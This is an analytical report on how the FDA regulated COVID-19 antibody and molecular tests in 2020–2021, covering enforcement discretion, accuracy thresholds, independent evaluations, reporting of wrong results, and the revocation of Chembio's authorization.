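Payment rules increased demand. The Trump administration required insurers to provide antibody tests free to patients, according to *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021). Shuren and Stenzel wrote that insurance covered uses that science did not support and that exceeded the FDA's limits.

A false positive does the most harm when people take it as proof of immunity, because someone who has never had the virus may then stop taking precautions. A warning about diagnosis will not prevent that. In May, the FDA published a template for EUA requests with proposed label text stating that nobody knows whether antibodies protect a person, but a seller that never applied for an EUA did not have to use that text.

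Congress pressed the FDA for both faster deployment and stricter oversight. Nine days after the letter calling for rapid deployment, a House subcommittee wrote to the FDA commissioner with concerns about consumer fraud. Its preliminary investigation had found that the FDA was letting companies sell tests without review and was not enforcing its rules against fraudulent ones.

### The reversal of May 4

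On May 4 the FDA ended the exemption for commercial antibody tests, citing inappropriate promotion, including for diagnosis, and poor results in independent government testing (*Policy for Coronavirus Disease-2019 Tests During the Public Health Emergency (Revised)*, 2020). Manufacturers had 10 business days to file an EUA request, counted from the date they notified the FDA or from May 4, whichever was later. Companies already selling tests had until May 18. The FDA gave antibody test makers less time than it gave makers of PCR kits because they were supposed to have finished validating their tests before selling them. It would remove companies that missed the deadline from its website and publicize their failure to file.

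The FDA had authorized only 12 antibody tests by then, most of them in the previous few days. More than 200 others were under review or in preliminary discussions with the agency. Shah and Shuren wrote that these included almost half of the tests that commercial manufacturers offered, so more than half were not in the FDA's review process.

Laboratories certified for high-complexity work remained exempt for antibody tests they had developed themselves. The FDA reasoned that a commercial kit could be distributed widely, while a laboratory's own test stayed in one place. It still encouraged these laboratories to apply for authorization.

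### What the thresholds meant

The May guidance set accuracy targets for antibody tests in general. An umbrella EUA issued the week before had set performance criteria only for tests evaluated by the National Cancer Institute or another government laboratory. The FDA now recommended that manufacturers use at least 75 samples without antibodies and at least 30 with them for each class of antibody the test claimed to detect. A test should agree with at least 90% of the positive samples and 95% of the negative ones. These figures estimate sensitivity and specificity, using PCR results as a proxy for who had been infected. For tests that report two classes of antibody separately, the minimum was 90% for IgG and 70% for IgM, which forms slightly earlier in an infection. The FDA presented the thresholds as recommendations and told developers they could propose other approaches, although West and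 colleagues describe the thresholds as requirements.

A test that only just met these targets would mislead many people in a place with few past infections. By the CDC's figures, about half of its positive results would be false when 5% of people have antibodies. Testing 1,000 people would produce 18 true positives and 49 false ones if 2% had antibodies, and nine true and about 50 false if 1% did. At 5%, a test with 90% sensitivity would need about 99.5% specificity for nine out of ten positive results to be true.

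The recommended study was also too small to ensure that a passing test had even 95% specificity. With 75 negative samples, a test could give three false positives and still pass, so a test whose true specificity was 93% would pass about one time in five. Even a perfect score on 75 samples would show, with 95% confidence, only that specificity was at least about 96%. West and colleagues recommended at least 100 positive and 100 negative samples. A perfect score on 100 negative samples would raise that minimum to about 97%, well below the 99.5% that the CDC wanted for populations with little exposure.

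The FDA had a good reason to ask for only 30 positive samples, because samples from confirmed patients were limited. Asking for only 75 negative samples is harder to justify, because blood collected before the pandemic could not contain antibodies to the new virus, and the FDA's own template suggested using US samples from before December 2019.

The agency acknowledged the problem with low prevalence. Shah and Shuren wrote that even a high-performing test might give as many false results as true ones where infections were rare, and that some people might need two tests. The template suggested that makers of rapid strip tests tell users to consider confirming a positive result with a different test. The thresholds were therefore reasonable for surveys that corrected for error, or for use with a second test, but too low for a single test to show whether someone in a town with few infections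 had had the virus.

### The officials' verdict and the case for early access

Shuren and Stenzel wrote in 2021 that, with what they had learned, they would not have allowed antibody tests on the market without review and authorization. They acknowledged that other factors had contributed, including officials "touting the potential usefulness of these tests for reopening the economy" (quoted in MedTech Dive), but added that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen" (quoted in Fierce Biotech). They had planned to revisit the policy once the FDA had authorized several tests, according to excerpts in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). They recommended that the government prepare research plans for future outbreaks and set up a way to evaluate tests before the next one begins. In 2020 the government had to build that capacity at the National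 Cancer Institute while the tests were already on sale.

Their criticism of the policy is credible because the policy was their own work, and Shuren had helped write the defense of it published on May 4. Officials have a motive to blame outside pressure, but West and colleagues describe the political demand similarly.

Experience abroad also suggests that the policy was not the only cause. West and colleagues report that the United Kingdom found millions of antibody tests unusable after Oxford University checked them, and that Denmark returned more than a million. The FDA's policy did not apply in either country. Sellers would probably have offered poor tests to American buyers anyway, but the policy made it easier to sell them legally.

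Some defended early access in 2020. According to RAPS's *FDA tightens oversight of antibody tests for COVID*, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn called flexibility "critical" in mid-March because of the emergency and because the tests were not to be used as the sole basis for diagnosis. Shah and Shuren argued that the first tests had produced useful information, and that several certified laboratories had checked commercial tests themselves and used only those that suited their purpose. The FDA wrote in its May guidance that the policy had succeeded in encouraging companies to develop antibody tests.

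The number of tests is a poor measure of success, since a survey needs one test with known error rates and gains little from 160 others. The example of the certified laboratories is more persuasive, but Shah and Shuren did not say how many had done such checks. The example also supports only a limited form of early access, in which expert users test a product before relying on it. A later *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* takes a similar position. It favors an EUA process that lets laboratories use their own tests in an emergency, but lists the 2020 exception for antibody tests as one cause of problems.

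Requiring review from the start would also have had drawbacks. The FDA authorized its first antibody test, made by Cellex, on April 1, so review was possible within weeks. But it had authorized only 12 by early May, and moving faster would have taken reviewers away from PCR tests, which were in short supply. The United States would probably have had about a dozen antibody tests that spring instead of more than 160. That might have been enough for research if the makers could produce enough of them, but it would not have met the public demand for proof of immunity, which no antibody test could provide.

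### Tolerated and authorized products

The FDA tolerated the antibody tests on its notification list but had not authorized them, so their sellers had none of the reporting duties that come with an EUA. In the May template, a manufacturer with an EUA also commits to keeping records of purchases or use, which matter once a product has to be withdrawn, and to opening them to inspection. Companies selling under the March policy made no such commitment.

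The FDA could still act against a test it had tolerated, because enforcement discretion does not make an unapproved product lawful. But it had no authorization to revoke and no EUA conditions to enforce. The agency could remove the test from its website and tell the company to stop selling it, but without purchase records it would have struggled to find the kits already sold.

Under the May 4 policy, a manufacturer that filed on time could keep selling its test while it waited for a decision, and the conditions of authorization would apply only if the FDA granted the EUA. Laboratories that used their own antibody tests could continue without applying.

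## How poor tests were found

When the pandemic began, there were already two ways to find a bad test. Laboratories verify a new kit before using it on patients, and these checks exposed the CDC's faulty kits within days. FDA staff reviewing developers' applications found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories. Neither method helped much with antibody tests in the spring of 2020, because sellers did not have to apply for authorization and buyers could check a kit only if they had blood samples of known status.

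The government began testing antibody kits in its own laboratories. It also sent makers of molecular tests a standard viral sample, collected reports of wrong results, and watched for mutations that could make a working test fail.

### The National Cancer Institute evaluation

In April 2020, the FDA arranged for the National Cancer Institute (NCI) to evaluate antibody tests. The NCI had a laboratory that measured antibodies for research on human papillomavirus vaccines, and its scientists had helped respond to SARS, Ebola and Zika. An FDA official told the HHS Office of Inspector General that, to the agency's knowledge, the US government had never before formally tested diagnostic products and used the results in regulatory decisions.

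The evaluation covered kits already on sale and kits that FDA reviewers needed more data on. Shah and Shuren noted that it also included kits whose makers had submitted nothing for review. The government could therefore check a product without waiting for its maker to apply.

The laboratory ran every kit on a panel of 110 frozen blood samples. Thirty came from people whose infection a molecular test had confirmed, and 80 were collected before 2020, before the virus was known to be circulating in the United States. Ten of the 80 came from people with HIV, so the team could check whether their antibodies caused false positives. At least two laboratories checked each sample before it was added to the panel.

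For each kit, the FDA published sensitivity and specificity with 95% confidence intervals, and the positive predictive value in a population where 5% have antibodies. The scoring was strict. Borderline results on laboratory-plate tests counted as errors, and a kit that reported IgM and IgG antibodies separately counted as positive if either line appeared. This gave such kits two chances to produce a false positive for the same person. A kit from BioMedomics had a specificity of 95.0% for IgM and 96.2% for IgG, but 92.5% for the two together.

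Results varied widely:

| Maker of the kit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value at 5% prevalence | Status in the FDA's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | Authorized |
| Biohit | 96.7% | 95.0% | 50.4% | Authorized |
| CTK Biotech | 100% | 98.8% | 80.8% | Removed from notification list |
| Cellex | 76.7% | 100% | 100% | Withdrawn by its maker |
| Chembio | 82.1% | 81.2% | 18.7% | Authorization revoked |
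| Fosun | 36.7% | 95.0% | 27.8% | Withdrawn by its maker |
| RayBiotech | 70.0% | 57.5% | 8.0% | Removed from notification list |
| Nantong Egens | 76.7% | 50.0% | 7.5% | Removed from notification list |

The Nantong Egens kit wrongly marked half of the pre-pandemic samples positive. In a town where 5% of people had antibodies, more than nine in ten of the kit's positive results would have been false.

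On April 1, the FDA authorized its first antibody test, made by Cellex. When the laboratory tried the kit on May 8, it found antibodies in 23 of the 30 positive samples. The confidence interval, 59% to 88%, was entirely below the 90% that the FDA had recommended four days earlier. For IgM alone, the kit found two of 30. The FDA had also authorized Chembio's kit. The FDA's review of applications thus did not reliably keep out weak tests, although both kits did far better than the worst of the unreviewed ones.

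A test's status is a poor guide to its quality, because the FDA removed tests from its list either when the maker had not applied for an EUA in reasonable time or when the agency had decided against granting one. CTK Biotech's kit came off the list even though it scored better than several authorized ones.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA had found by early 2021 that two-thirds of the EUA requests for antibody tests that the NCI evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The share for the whole market was probably different. Reviewers sent the NCI some kits because they doubted the data, which would raise the figure. The figure also leaves out companies that never applied for an EUA, whose kits may well have been worse.

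### What a panel of 110 samples could and could not catch

A panel this small reliably exposes very bad tests but more easily misses moderate faults. A kit with a true specificity of 80% would almost never get at least 76 of the 80 negative samples right, the score needed for 95%. But a kit with a true sensitivity of 80% would get at least 27 of the 30 positive samples right about one time in eight, and so appear to meet the 90% target.

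Abbott's test made no errors on the 80 negative samples, so its estimated positive predictive value at 5% prevalence was 100%. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 100%, which left a lot of doubt about how the test would perform where infections were rare.

The choice of samples also affected the scores. The laboratory tested one lot of a Biocan kit on two panels. The kit found IgM in 22 of 30 positive samples on one panel and in 8 of 30 on the other. Its combined score barely changed, from 86.7% to 83.3%, because the IgG line detected positive samples that the IgM line missed.

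The FDA warned that the samples were not a random selection and might not reflect the antibody levels of real patients. All 30 positive samples contained both IgM and IgG, so the panel could not show whether a kit could distinguish them. The laboratory used only serum and plasma, the liquid parts of blood, while many rapid kits were meant for a drop of whole blood from a finger.

Panel results also gave little indication of how a kit would perform in the first days of illness. In *Evaluation of Commercial Rapid Lateral Flow Tests*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues (2021) tried six rapid antibody tests on 210 samples taken from 89 patients at different times. The tests detected antibodies in 19% to 41% of samples from the first three days of symptoms and in 80% to 96% of samples taken after two weeks. A rapid test could therefore do well on a panel of strongly positive samples and still miss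 most patients in an emergency department.

Despite these limits, 110 samples were plenty to identify the kits that most needed catching, because those kits gave wrong results on a fifth or more of the samples.

The laboratory had begun evaluating kits by April 21, five weeks after the FDA opened the market, but the first results did not appear until June 4. CDC's *FDA Posts Information from Independent Evaluations of COVID-19 Serological Tests* (2020) explains that the FDA listed only tests on which it had already made a decision. This protected makers from publicity over preliminary results, but it also meant that a hospital choosing a kit in May could not see data the government already held.

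### A standard sample for molecular tests

Each maker of a PCR or other molecular test had validated it on its own samples, many of them contrived. The FDA could check that each test worked, but it could not easily tell which tests were more sensitive. In February 2020 it obtained live virus to make a reference panel, a set of identical samples for every developer to test. It had also made a panel for Zika tests, according to FDA text that the biotechnology company Applied DNA Sciences reproduced.

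The panel is used to measure a test's limit of detection, the lowest concentration of virus that the test reliably detects. FDA's *SARS-CoV-2 Reference Panel Comparative Data* describes five tubes. The first holds heat-inactivated virus at a known concentration, about 180 million detectable units per milliliter. The developer finds roughly how far this sample can be diluted before the test stops detecting the virus, then repeats the measurement around that point to confirm the limit. The FDA doesn't tell the developer what the other four tubes contain. These are used to confirm the developer's figure and to check whether the test reacts to the related virus that causes MERS.

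Blinding was important because the developers, not the government, ran the panel. A developer could choose its best staff and a good batch of reagents, but it could not adjust its results to match the correct answers.

The FDA published the first results, for 55 tests, on September 15, 2020 (American Hospital Association, 2020). A later release covered almost 200. Medtech Insight's *FDA Releases COVID-19 Test Performance Data* reports that the two most sensitive tests, from PerkinElmer and Viracor Eurofins, detected the virus at 180 units per milliliter, a millionfold dilution of the original sample. Some other authorized tests needed more than a thousand times as much virus.

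With a gap that large, two authorized tests could give opposite results for the same person on the same day, particularly early in an infection, when there is little virus to find. But a high detection limit does not by itself make a test bad. A less sensitive test will still find many people who carry a lot of virus, and a very sensitive one may pick up traces that linger after recovery. The figures helped users choose a test for a purpose and helped reviewers see which products stood out.

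The panel could not detect a bad batch, such as the contaminated CDC kits, because it measured a single run performed by the developer. It also tested only the laboratory step, while many false negatives arise earlier, when someone takes a poor swab.

How many tests were assessed depended on the developers' cooperation. In *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Shuren and Stenzel wrote that the FDA had so far authorized every Covid-19 test on the condition that it be assessed with the agency's reference panels. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA also published a table of the developers it had contacted, showing which had replied and which had returned data. A laboratory looking for a test could therefore see which developers' results were missing.

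The FDA also tried to close the gap in evidence left by validating tests on contrived samples. According to the GAO, it required developers of the 59 tests it had authorized on such samples to repeat their validation later with patient specimens. This was a sensible use of temporary authorization because developers could start with weak evidence but had to produce better evidence while their tests were in use.

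### Reports of wrong results

Once a test was in use, the FDA depended mainly on others to notice its failures. Manufacturers, hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities must report events in which a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. For Covid-19 tests, the FDA counted false positives and false negatives among these events. Doctors and patients could also report problems voluntarily.

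By the end of 2021, the FDA had received 18,432 reports about Covid-19 tests. Staff looked for signals, such as many reports about the same product, unusually severe consequences or a rising trend, instead of investigating each report. They then consulted the reviewers who had handled the test's application and, if the concern remained, asked the developer what it knew. The team had eight people in the second quarter of 2020, and the FDA later moved 12 more onto it. Officials told the GAO that the reassignments left gaps in the monitoring of other products, including work on recalls.

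Very few of the reports concerned tests without authorization, which the FDA knew least about. At the end of September 2021, these made up 370 of the 782 tests that the agency had authorized or allowed under enforcement discretion. FDA officials could identify five reports about them.

The officials suggested that few people were using these tests. That is possible, but the FDA had no count of the tests in use to check this. The GAO offered another explanation, that developers may not have known they had to report. FDA officials said the general reporting rules for medical devices applied to every developer, with or without an EUA. But authorized developers received a letter that made reporting a condition, while the FDA had not told the others about the duty in its policies or emails. It told them on November 15, 2021, after the GAO had raised the matter.

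A third possible reason is that 285 of the 370 tests were laboratory-developed, so only the laboratory that made each test used it. Nobody outside that laboratory would see enough results to spot a pattern, and the staff best placed to report a fault had designed the test themselves.

Even for authorized tests, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of failures, because a false result looks the same as a true one. Someone with a false negative may recover at home and never learn of the mistake, and someone with a false positive may isolate for ten days and assume they had an infection without symptoms. An error comes to light only if the person takes a second test or is obviously ill despite a negative result, and then someone still has to report it.

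Reports to the FDA could have missed most wrong results. According to CDC data that the GAO cites, US laboratories had performed more than 870 million molecular tests by May 1, 2022. If one result in a thousand was wrong, that would be 870,000 errors, about 47 times the number of reports the FDA had received by the end of 2021. Those reports also covered antigen and antibody tests, which the 870 million does not include.

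Raw report counts can also make a test look worse than it is, because a widely used test will attract more reports than a rarely used one of the same quality. To compare two tests, the FDA needed to know how many people had used each, but it didn't have those figures.

A 2020 law required laboratories to send the result of every Covid-19 test to the health secretary. FDA officials told the GAO that they could use laboratory data to look for brands whose results were out of line with the others, without waiting for a complaint. With more resources, they hoped to link test results to patients' health records, which would show how often a result matched the eventual diagnosis. In their 2020 article, Shuren and Stenzel describe a related project, the Covid-19 Diagnostics Evidence Accelerator, which the Reagan-Udall Foundation started in order to study the tests' performance using real-world data.

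### Good tests that new variants could spoil

A test can also fail because the virus changes. If a mutation alters the genetic sequence that a PCR test's primers match, the primers may no longer attach, and an infected person can get a negative result from a test that worked a month earlier. Mutations can also affect antigen and antibody tests by changing the proteins those tests rely on.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, when the CDC designed its test, it included N3, the component that later failed, so that the test could still recognize a virus of the SARS family if the new virus mutated. A test with several targets can still detect a virus when a mutation makes one target undetectable.

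In March 2020 the FDA began comparing the genetic sequences that authorized tests looked for with an international public database of virus sequences. Staff could detect a variant's effect on a test before any patient received a wrong result because of it, since they needed only the variant's sequence and the test's target sequence, not samples or complaints.

A mismatch found by the comparison may have no effect, or it may make a test slightly less sensitive, and someone has to run the test on the variant to find out. The FDA left most of that work to developers. It issued a public safety alert in January 2021 and guidance the following month. In September 2021 it changed the conditions of authorization for certain tests to require their developers to evaluate the effect of mutations and update the tests' labels. By the end of that year it had sent developers 164 letters with recommendations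 for investigating specific variants.

Those letters were requests to look into a possible problem, so they don't measure how many tests failed. The FDA's analysis also covered authorized tests. For a test on a notification list, the agency might not yet have read the application describing its design.

### Testing before and after buying

Other countries also found out late that their tests were poor. In March 2020 Spain returned rapid antigen tests after hospital laboratories found that they detected only about 30% of infections. The millions of antibody kits that the United Kingdom found unusable came from two Chinese companies, AllTest and Wondfo. India distributed kits from Wondfo and another Chinese company, Livzon. In late April the Indian Council of Medical Research told the states to stop using both because field checks had shown wide variation in sensitivity.

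All three companies' kits later did well in the American evaluation. In the FDA's data, two lots of Wondfo's kit together found antibodies in all 50 positive samples and gave one false positive in 127. AllTest's kit found all 30 and gave three false positives in 80. Livzon's kit found 44 of 50 and gave two false positives in 127.

The British and Indian authorities may still have been right. The American panel held strongly positive samples, and Fischer and colleagues found that a rapid kit can do much worse on people who have only just fallen ill. Whole blood, a different lot or an untrained reader could also have lowered the scores. A government that buys a kit needs to know how it performs on the people it plans to test, which the American panel could not show.

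Starting in April 2020, 41 Dutch laboratories pooled their evaluations of 47 commercial antibody tests, according to *Increasing the Efficiency of a National Laboratory Response to COVID-19*. For diagnosing patients, they wanted a sensitivity above 95% and a specificity above 98%, higher than the FDA's targets of 90% and 95%. They also separated results by severity of illness and time since symptoms began, which the American panel did not do.

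Their figures for Abbott's test show what this added:

| Samples | Tested positive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NCI/CDC panel, all confirmed infections | 27 of 30 | 90.0% |
| Netherlands, severe illness, after 14 days | 110 of 117 | 94.0% |
| Netherlands, mild illness, after 14 days | 74 of 83 | 89.2% |
| Netherlands, severe illness, first 14 days | 46 of 127 | 36.2% |
| Netherlands, mild illness, first 14 days | 1 of 13 | 7.7% |

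The two evaluations agree closely about people who were infected some weeks earlier, but only the Dutch results give a doctor reason not to use the test in the first two weeks. Seven laboratories also ran the test on 224 samples that should have been negative, and all came out negative. That rules out a specificity much below 99%, whereas the 80 samples in the American panel could rule out only a specificity below about 95%. Because the pooled results come from laboratories that used different samples, a difference between two tests may partly reflect which laboratories evaluated them.

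Canada sent a standard panel of samples to the laboratories that used the tests. The Government of Canada's *Comparison testing used by the CLRN's SARS-CoV-2 Program* describes how laboratories ran the samples through their own molecular testing process and sent the results to the national laboratory, which worked out detection limits for each system. Such a panel can reveal a fault in a laboratory's equipment or procedure that a developer's own measurements would not show.

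The most thorough comparison came too late to protect buyers in 2020. Australia's National Serology Reference Laboratory, working with the World Health Organization (WHO), evaluated 35 antibody kits suitable for low- and middle-income countries. Dimech, Curley and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*, found sensitivities from 60.1% to 100% and specificities from 56.0% to 100%. Only five kits gave no false reactions on 55 samples chosen because they might cause them.

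The same laboratory then ran the same samples through 25 automated tests, the kind that large laboratories run on machines. Dimech, Curley and Cai (2023) report in *Comprehensive, comparative evaluation of 25 automated SARS-CoV-2 serology assays* that these did better than the rapid kits. They add that few of the hundreds of antibody test studies had used one comprehensive set of samples across many products. Earlier, *Meta-analysis of the clinical performance of commercial SARS-CoV-2 nucleic acid and antibody* pooled published studies up to August 22, 2020. Among the estimates considered precise enough to report, none for rapid antibody tests reached 95% sensitivity, while three did for laboratory tests of two kinds.

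### Early and late detection

The methods differed by months in how soon they produced an answer:

| Method | When it first produced findings | Faults it was likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories verify a kit before use | February 10, 2020, days after the CDC shipped its kits | Errors that show up only on real patient samples |
| FDA compares tests with virus sequences | From March 2020, before a variant spreads | Poor manufacture and weak design |
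| NCI evaluates antibody kits | By April 21, 2020, five weeks after sales began | Moderate inaccuracy and failure in early illness |
| Developers run the FDA's reference panel | September 15, 2020, for the first 55 tests | Bad batches and poor swabbing |
| FDA reviews applications for tests already in use | Up to 359 days after a test joined the list | Faults that the developer's data did not show |
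| Users and developers report errors | Throughout, but with five reports on unauthorized tests | Errors that nobody recognized |

Some commercial antibody tests stayed on a notification list for as long as 359 days before the FDA declined to authorize them, according to the GAO. Reviewers could find serious faults, but laboratories could have been using some tests for most of a year before reviewers reached them.

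In the early methods, someone already had the material needed to check the test, whether a control sample or a genetic sequence, and did not have to wait for the developer or a patient to come forward. Incident reporting had neither advantage. It was nearly useless as the main check on unreviewed products, but it is still worth having because it can catch failures that appear only once a test is in wide use, such as a bad batch that gets past a laboratory's own checks.

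According to RAPS, the evaluation capacity that Shuren and Stenzel wanted in place before the next outbreak would also reduce developers' need to search for patient samples. But no laboratory can check an antibody test without blood from people who have had the disease, and little was available in March 2020. For the antibody kits, a standing laboratory could have saved at most the five weeks between the opening of the market and the first evaluations. Another six weeks passed before the public saw any results. Laboratory capacity did not cause that delay, and the FDA could have shortened it by publishing sooner.

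## How poor tests were taken out of use

Once the FDA had evidence that a test was poor, it still had to stop sales and deal with the kits laboratories had already bought. Officials told the GAO that they first tried to work with the developer to fix a problem and moved to stronger measures if that did not work in time.

### Six tools

The FDA can informally ask a company to fix a problem, and it takes no formal step if the company does so. The GAO counted 202 instances by September 30, 2021, in which companies responded to such requests by deleting wording that falsely called a test FDA-approved or by withdrawing the test. The count combines the two outcomes, so it doesn't show how many poor tests left the market this way.

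In a warning letter, the FDA tells a company which law it has broken and sets a deadline for explaining how it will fix the violation. The letter does not itself remove a product, but the FDA may take enforcement action if the company does nothing. According to the CDC's *FDA Updates Website, Issues Warning Letters, and Revokes Chembio EUA* (2020), the FDA sent three such letters about antibody tests in June 2020, to a Hong Kong company, the website Antibodiescheck.com and a Chicago dental business trading as My COVID19 Club.

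The FDA removes tests from its notification list when it had tolerated them without review. These tests have no authorization to revoke, so the FDA withdraws its public statement that it does not object to them and expects the company to stop distributing them. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Warns Certain COVID-19 Serology/Antibody Tests Should Not Be Used* reproduces the FDA's three reasons for removing an antibody test: serious performance problems that the maker had not fixed in time, failure to apply for an EUA within a reasonable period, and voluntary withdrawal by the maker.

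An import alert lets border staff detain a product without examining it. The FDA can issue one if a product merely appears to violate the law. It also put tests on import alert when it had turned down an EUA request or the developer had withdrawn one. Import alerts work well against foreign sellers who ignore letters, but they do nothing about kits already in the country.

In a recall, the maker removes a product from the market or corrects it. The FDA can order a recall of a device linked to death or serious health problems, but it has rarely needed to. Normally the company starts the recall, tells the FDA the reason and who bought the product, and carries it out under the agency's supervision. A recall is the only one of the six tools designed to retrieve or repair kits already sold, and it can be used for tests that were never authorized. In April 2021 one developer recalled an antibody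 test and an antigen test because they were likely to give false results and the FDA had authorized neither.

Revocation ends an EUA before the emergency declaration behind it ends, and so applies only to tests that have one.

The FDA could also leave a test on the market and change how people used it. It sent ten letters to laboratory staff and health workers and issued five safety communications for the general public. In October 2021, for example, it warned laboratories that two Abbott molecular tests could give false positives without a software update.

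### The legal grounds for revocation

The law gives three grounds for revoking an EUA:

1. The circumstances that justified the emergency declaration no longer exist.
2. The product no longer meets the criteria for issuing an EUA.
3. Other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety.

To use the second ground against a poor test, the FDA has to conclude that it is no longer reasonable to believe that the test may be effective or that its benefits outweigh its risks. This is the same low standard the test met to be authorized, so a mediocre test can still meet it. The third ground gives the agency more discretion. Under either ground, it must publish its reasons.

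### Revocation did little of the work

The GAO compiled the FDA's actions on Covid-19 tests, mostly to the end of 2021:

| Tool | Number | Effect on kits already in laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | 202 instances (to September 30, 2021) | Depends on what the company agrees to |
| Warning letter | 33 | None directly |
| Removal from the notification list | 268 commercial antibody tests (to July 30, 2021) | FDA advises laboratories to stop using them |
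| Import alert | 348 tests from 248 firms | None |
| Recall | 42, four of them in the most serious class | Maker retrieves or corrects them |
| Revocation | 16, two of them for poor performance | Ends permission to distribute the test |

Adding up the rows would count some tests more than once, because the FDA could refuse a test an EUA, take it off the list and put it on import alert. The rows also measure different things, and some of the actions concerned false claims or missing paperwork. Even so, the FDA removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list and revoked the EUAs of two antibody tests for poor performance.

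Of the other 14 revocations, 13 came at the developer's request, in some cases because the test was no longer used, and one came because the test had gained full marketing authorization. None of the GAO's reasons fits the umbrella authorization for antibody tests evaluated by government laboratories, which the FDA (2020) revoked on July 21, 2020, so the tally apparently leaves it out.

Revocation was rare partly because the FDA could revoke only authorizations it had granted, and most of the poor antibody tests had none. Its review of applications also kept some weak tests from getting an EUA, and companies often had reason to withdraw a failing test before the FDA acted. The FDA revoked two EUAs for poor performance, Chembio's and, it appears, Autobio's. Autobio's test identified only half of the positive samples in a government evaluation, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Pulls Chembio’s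 Rapid Test As Purge Of ‘Inaccurate’ Antibody Tests Continues*.

### The Chembio revocation

Chembio Diagnostic Systems, a New York company, made a rapid test that detected two classes of antibody, IgM and IgG, in a drop of blood. A small electronic reader measured the strength of each test line, and a reading of 25 or more counted as positive. The FDA authorized the test on April 14, 2020.

The evidence for Chembio's antibody test was limited but fairly good. According to the label from Chembio (2020), the test found antibodies in 29 of 31 samples from patients with a positive PCR test, and both misses were in samples taken seven to ten days after symptoms began. It was correctly negative for 118 of 125 samples collected before the pandemic, and all seven false positives were among the 100 samples from Brazil. These figures already implied that fewer than half of positive results would be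 true in a population where 5% had antibodies. The FDA's summary put the share at 46.8%, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA revokes Chembio's antibody test authorization after new HHS validation results*.

In its authorization letter, the FDA (2020) waived the usual federal rules on manufacturing quality. It also required Chembio to take part in the NCI's evaluation and to record which laboratories received tests and how many. Chembio began shipping to American customers in late April.

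The FDA soon had concerns about Chembio's test, and the additional data the company sent on April 29 and May 15 did not resolve them. The kit then performed much worse on the NCI's panel than its label indicated, missing five of 28 positive samples and wrongly marking 15 of 80 negative samples as positive. Four of those 15 errors came from the ten samples from people with HIV, but specificity was only 84% even without those samples.

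On May 22 the FDA emailed Chembio that its test "may put patients at unreasonable risk of harm due to inaccurate results" and gave the company three days to show that it could deal with the problem. Chembio replied in two. It had traced the false positives to the newer of its two readers, the one used in the evaluation, and had raised that reader's cut-off from 25 to 35. By its account, the newer reader then gave results equivalent to those of the older one. It recalculated the NCI's results with the new cut-off:

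| | Label, April 2020 | NCI panel | NCI panel, new cut-off | FDA's minimum for a panel of 30 positive and 75 negative samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, either antibody | 93.5% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, IgG | 87.1% | 78.6% | 75.0% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, IgM | 77.4% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 70% |
| Specificity | 94.4% | 81.2% | 93.5% | 95% |

In its revocation letter of June 16, the FDA rejected this for two reasons. Under the EUA, Chembio could not change the cut-off without the agency's agreement, which it had not requested, so it would need a new authorization to sell the modified test. The more important reason was that the modified test still missed too many positive samples. The FDA concluded that it was no longer reasonable to believe the test may be effective or that its benefits outweighed its risks, and that the danger from false results was a separate reason to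 revoke. It therefore relied on both the second and third legal grounds.

Chembio's correction had some merit. The new cut-off brought specificity almost back to the level on the label, although the company had tried it on the same samples that exposed the problem, and fresh samples would have been stronger evidence. The remaining case against the test rested on sensitivity, which was measured on only 28 samples. A test with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss five or more of 28 about one time in seven, so the combined result could have been due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the IgG result, because such a test would detect 21 or fewer of 28 less than one time in fifty.

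The FDA also had evidence beyond the NCI panel. FDA's *Revocation of Authorization of Emergency Use of an In Vitro Diagnostic Device* (2020) refers to three evaluations since the authorization, two of them by independent bodies, that all showed performance below what the label claimed. Outsiders cannot fully check this because the agency blacked out some figures in the published letter.

Chembio disputed the decision in its quarterly report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2020). It stood by its clinical data and argued that a panel of pre-selected samples might not reflect performance in real use or on finger-prick blood. The point about the panel is fair, and the NCI report acknowledged it too. Chembio also complained that the FDA had changed its policy, and that under the original letter the NCI results were to be used only to revise the label.

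The letter did tell Chembio to update its label after the evaluation, but it also stated that the FDA could revoke the EUA. The change in policy probably mattered less than Chembio suggested, and less than the new results. The company's original data met all but one of the minimum scores that the FDA had by June for larger sets of samples. The exception was a requirement on the lower end of the confidence interval for IgG.

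The FDA revoked the authorization of Chembio's test 63 days after granting it. Chembio could legally sell the test throughout, including for at least 25 days after the FDA had the NCI's results. The revocation was still fast compared with what happened to many unreviewed tests. The FDA did not have to wait for complaints because it had made participation in an independent evaluation a condition of the EUA.

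### Kits already sold and results already given

The revocation took effect on the date of the letter, with no notice period. MedTech Dive found that the next morning the company's website still described the test as authorized.

On June 18, two days after the letter, Chembio began a recall. The record reproduced by RegDataLab (2020) lists 7,674 kits, or 153,480 tests, distributed nationwide. This is an upper limit on what Chembio could have recovered, because laboratories could not return tests they had already used. The record classes the recall as voluntary, although the stated reason was the FDA's revocation. The recall stayed open until August 11, 2021, almost 14 months.

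Chembio could contact its customers because its EUA had required it to keep track of them, a duty that sellers of unreviewed antibody tests did not have.

Patients were in a weaker position than laboratories. In its public announcement of the revocation, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, the FDA told Chembio to stop distributing the test but gave no advice to people who already had a result from it. If a laboratory had tested 1,000 people in a place where 5% had antibodies, about 178 would have received false positives by the NCI's figures, compared with about 53 by the label's. Stony Brook University Hospital had also used the test in research, to confirm that recovered patients had enough antibodies to donate plasma for a treatment trial.

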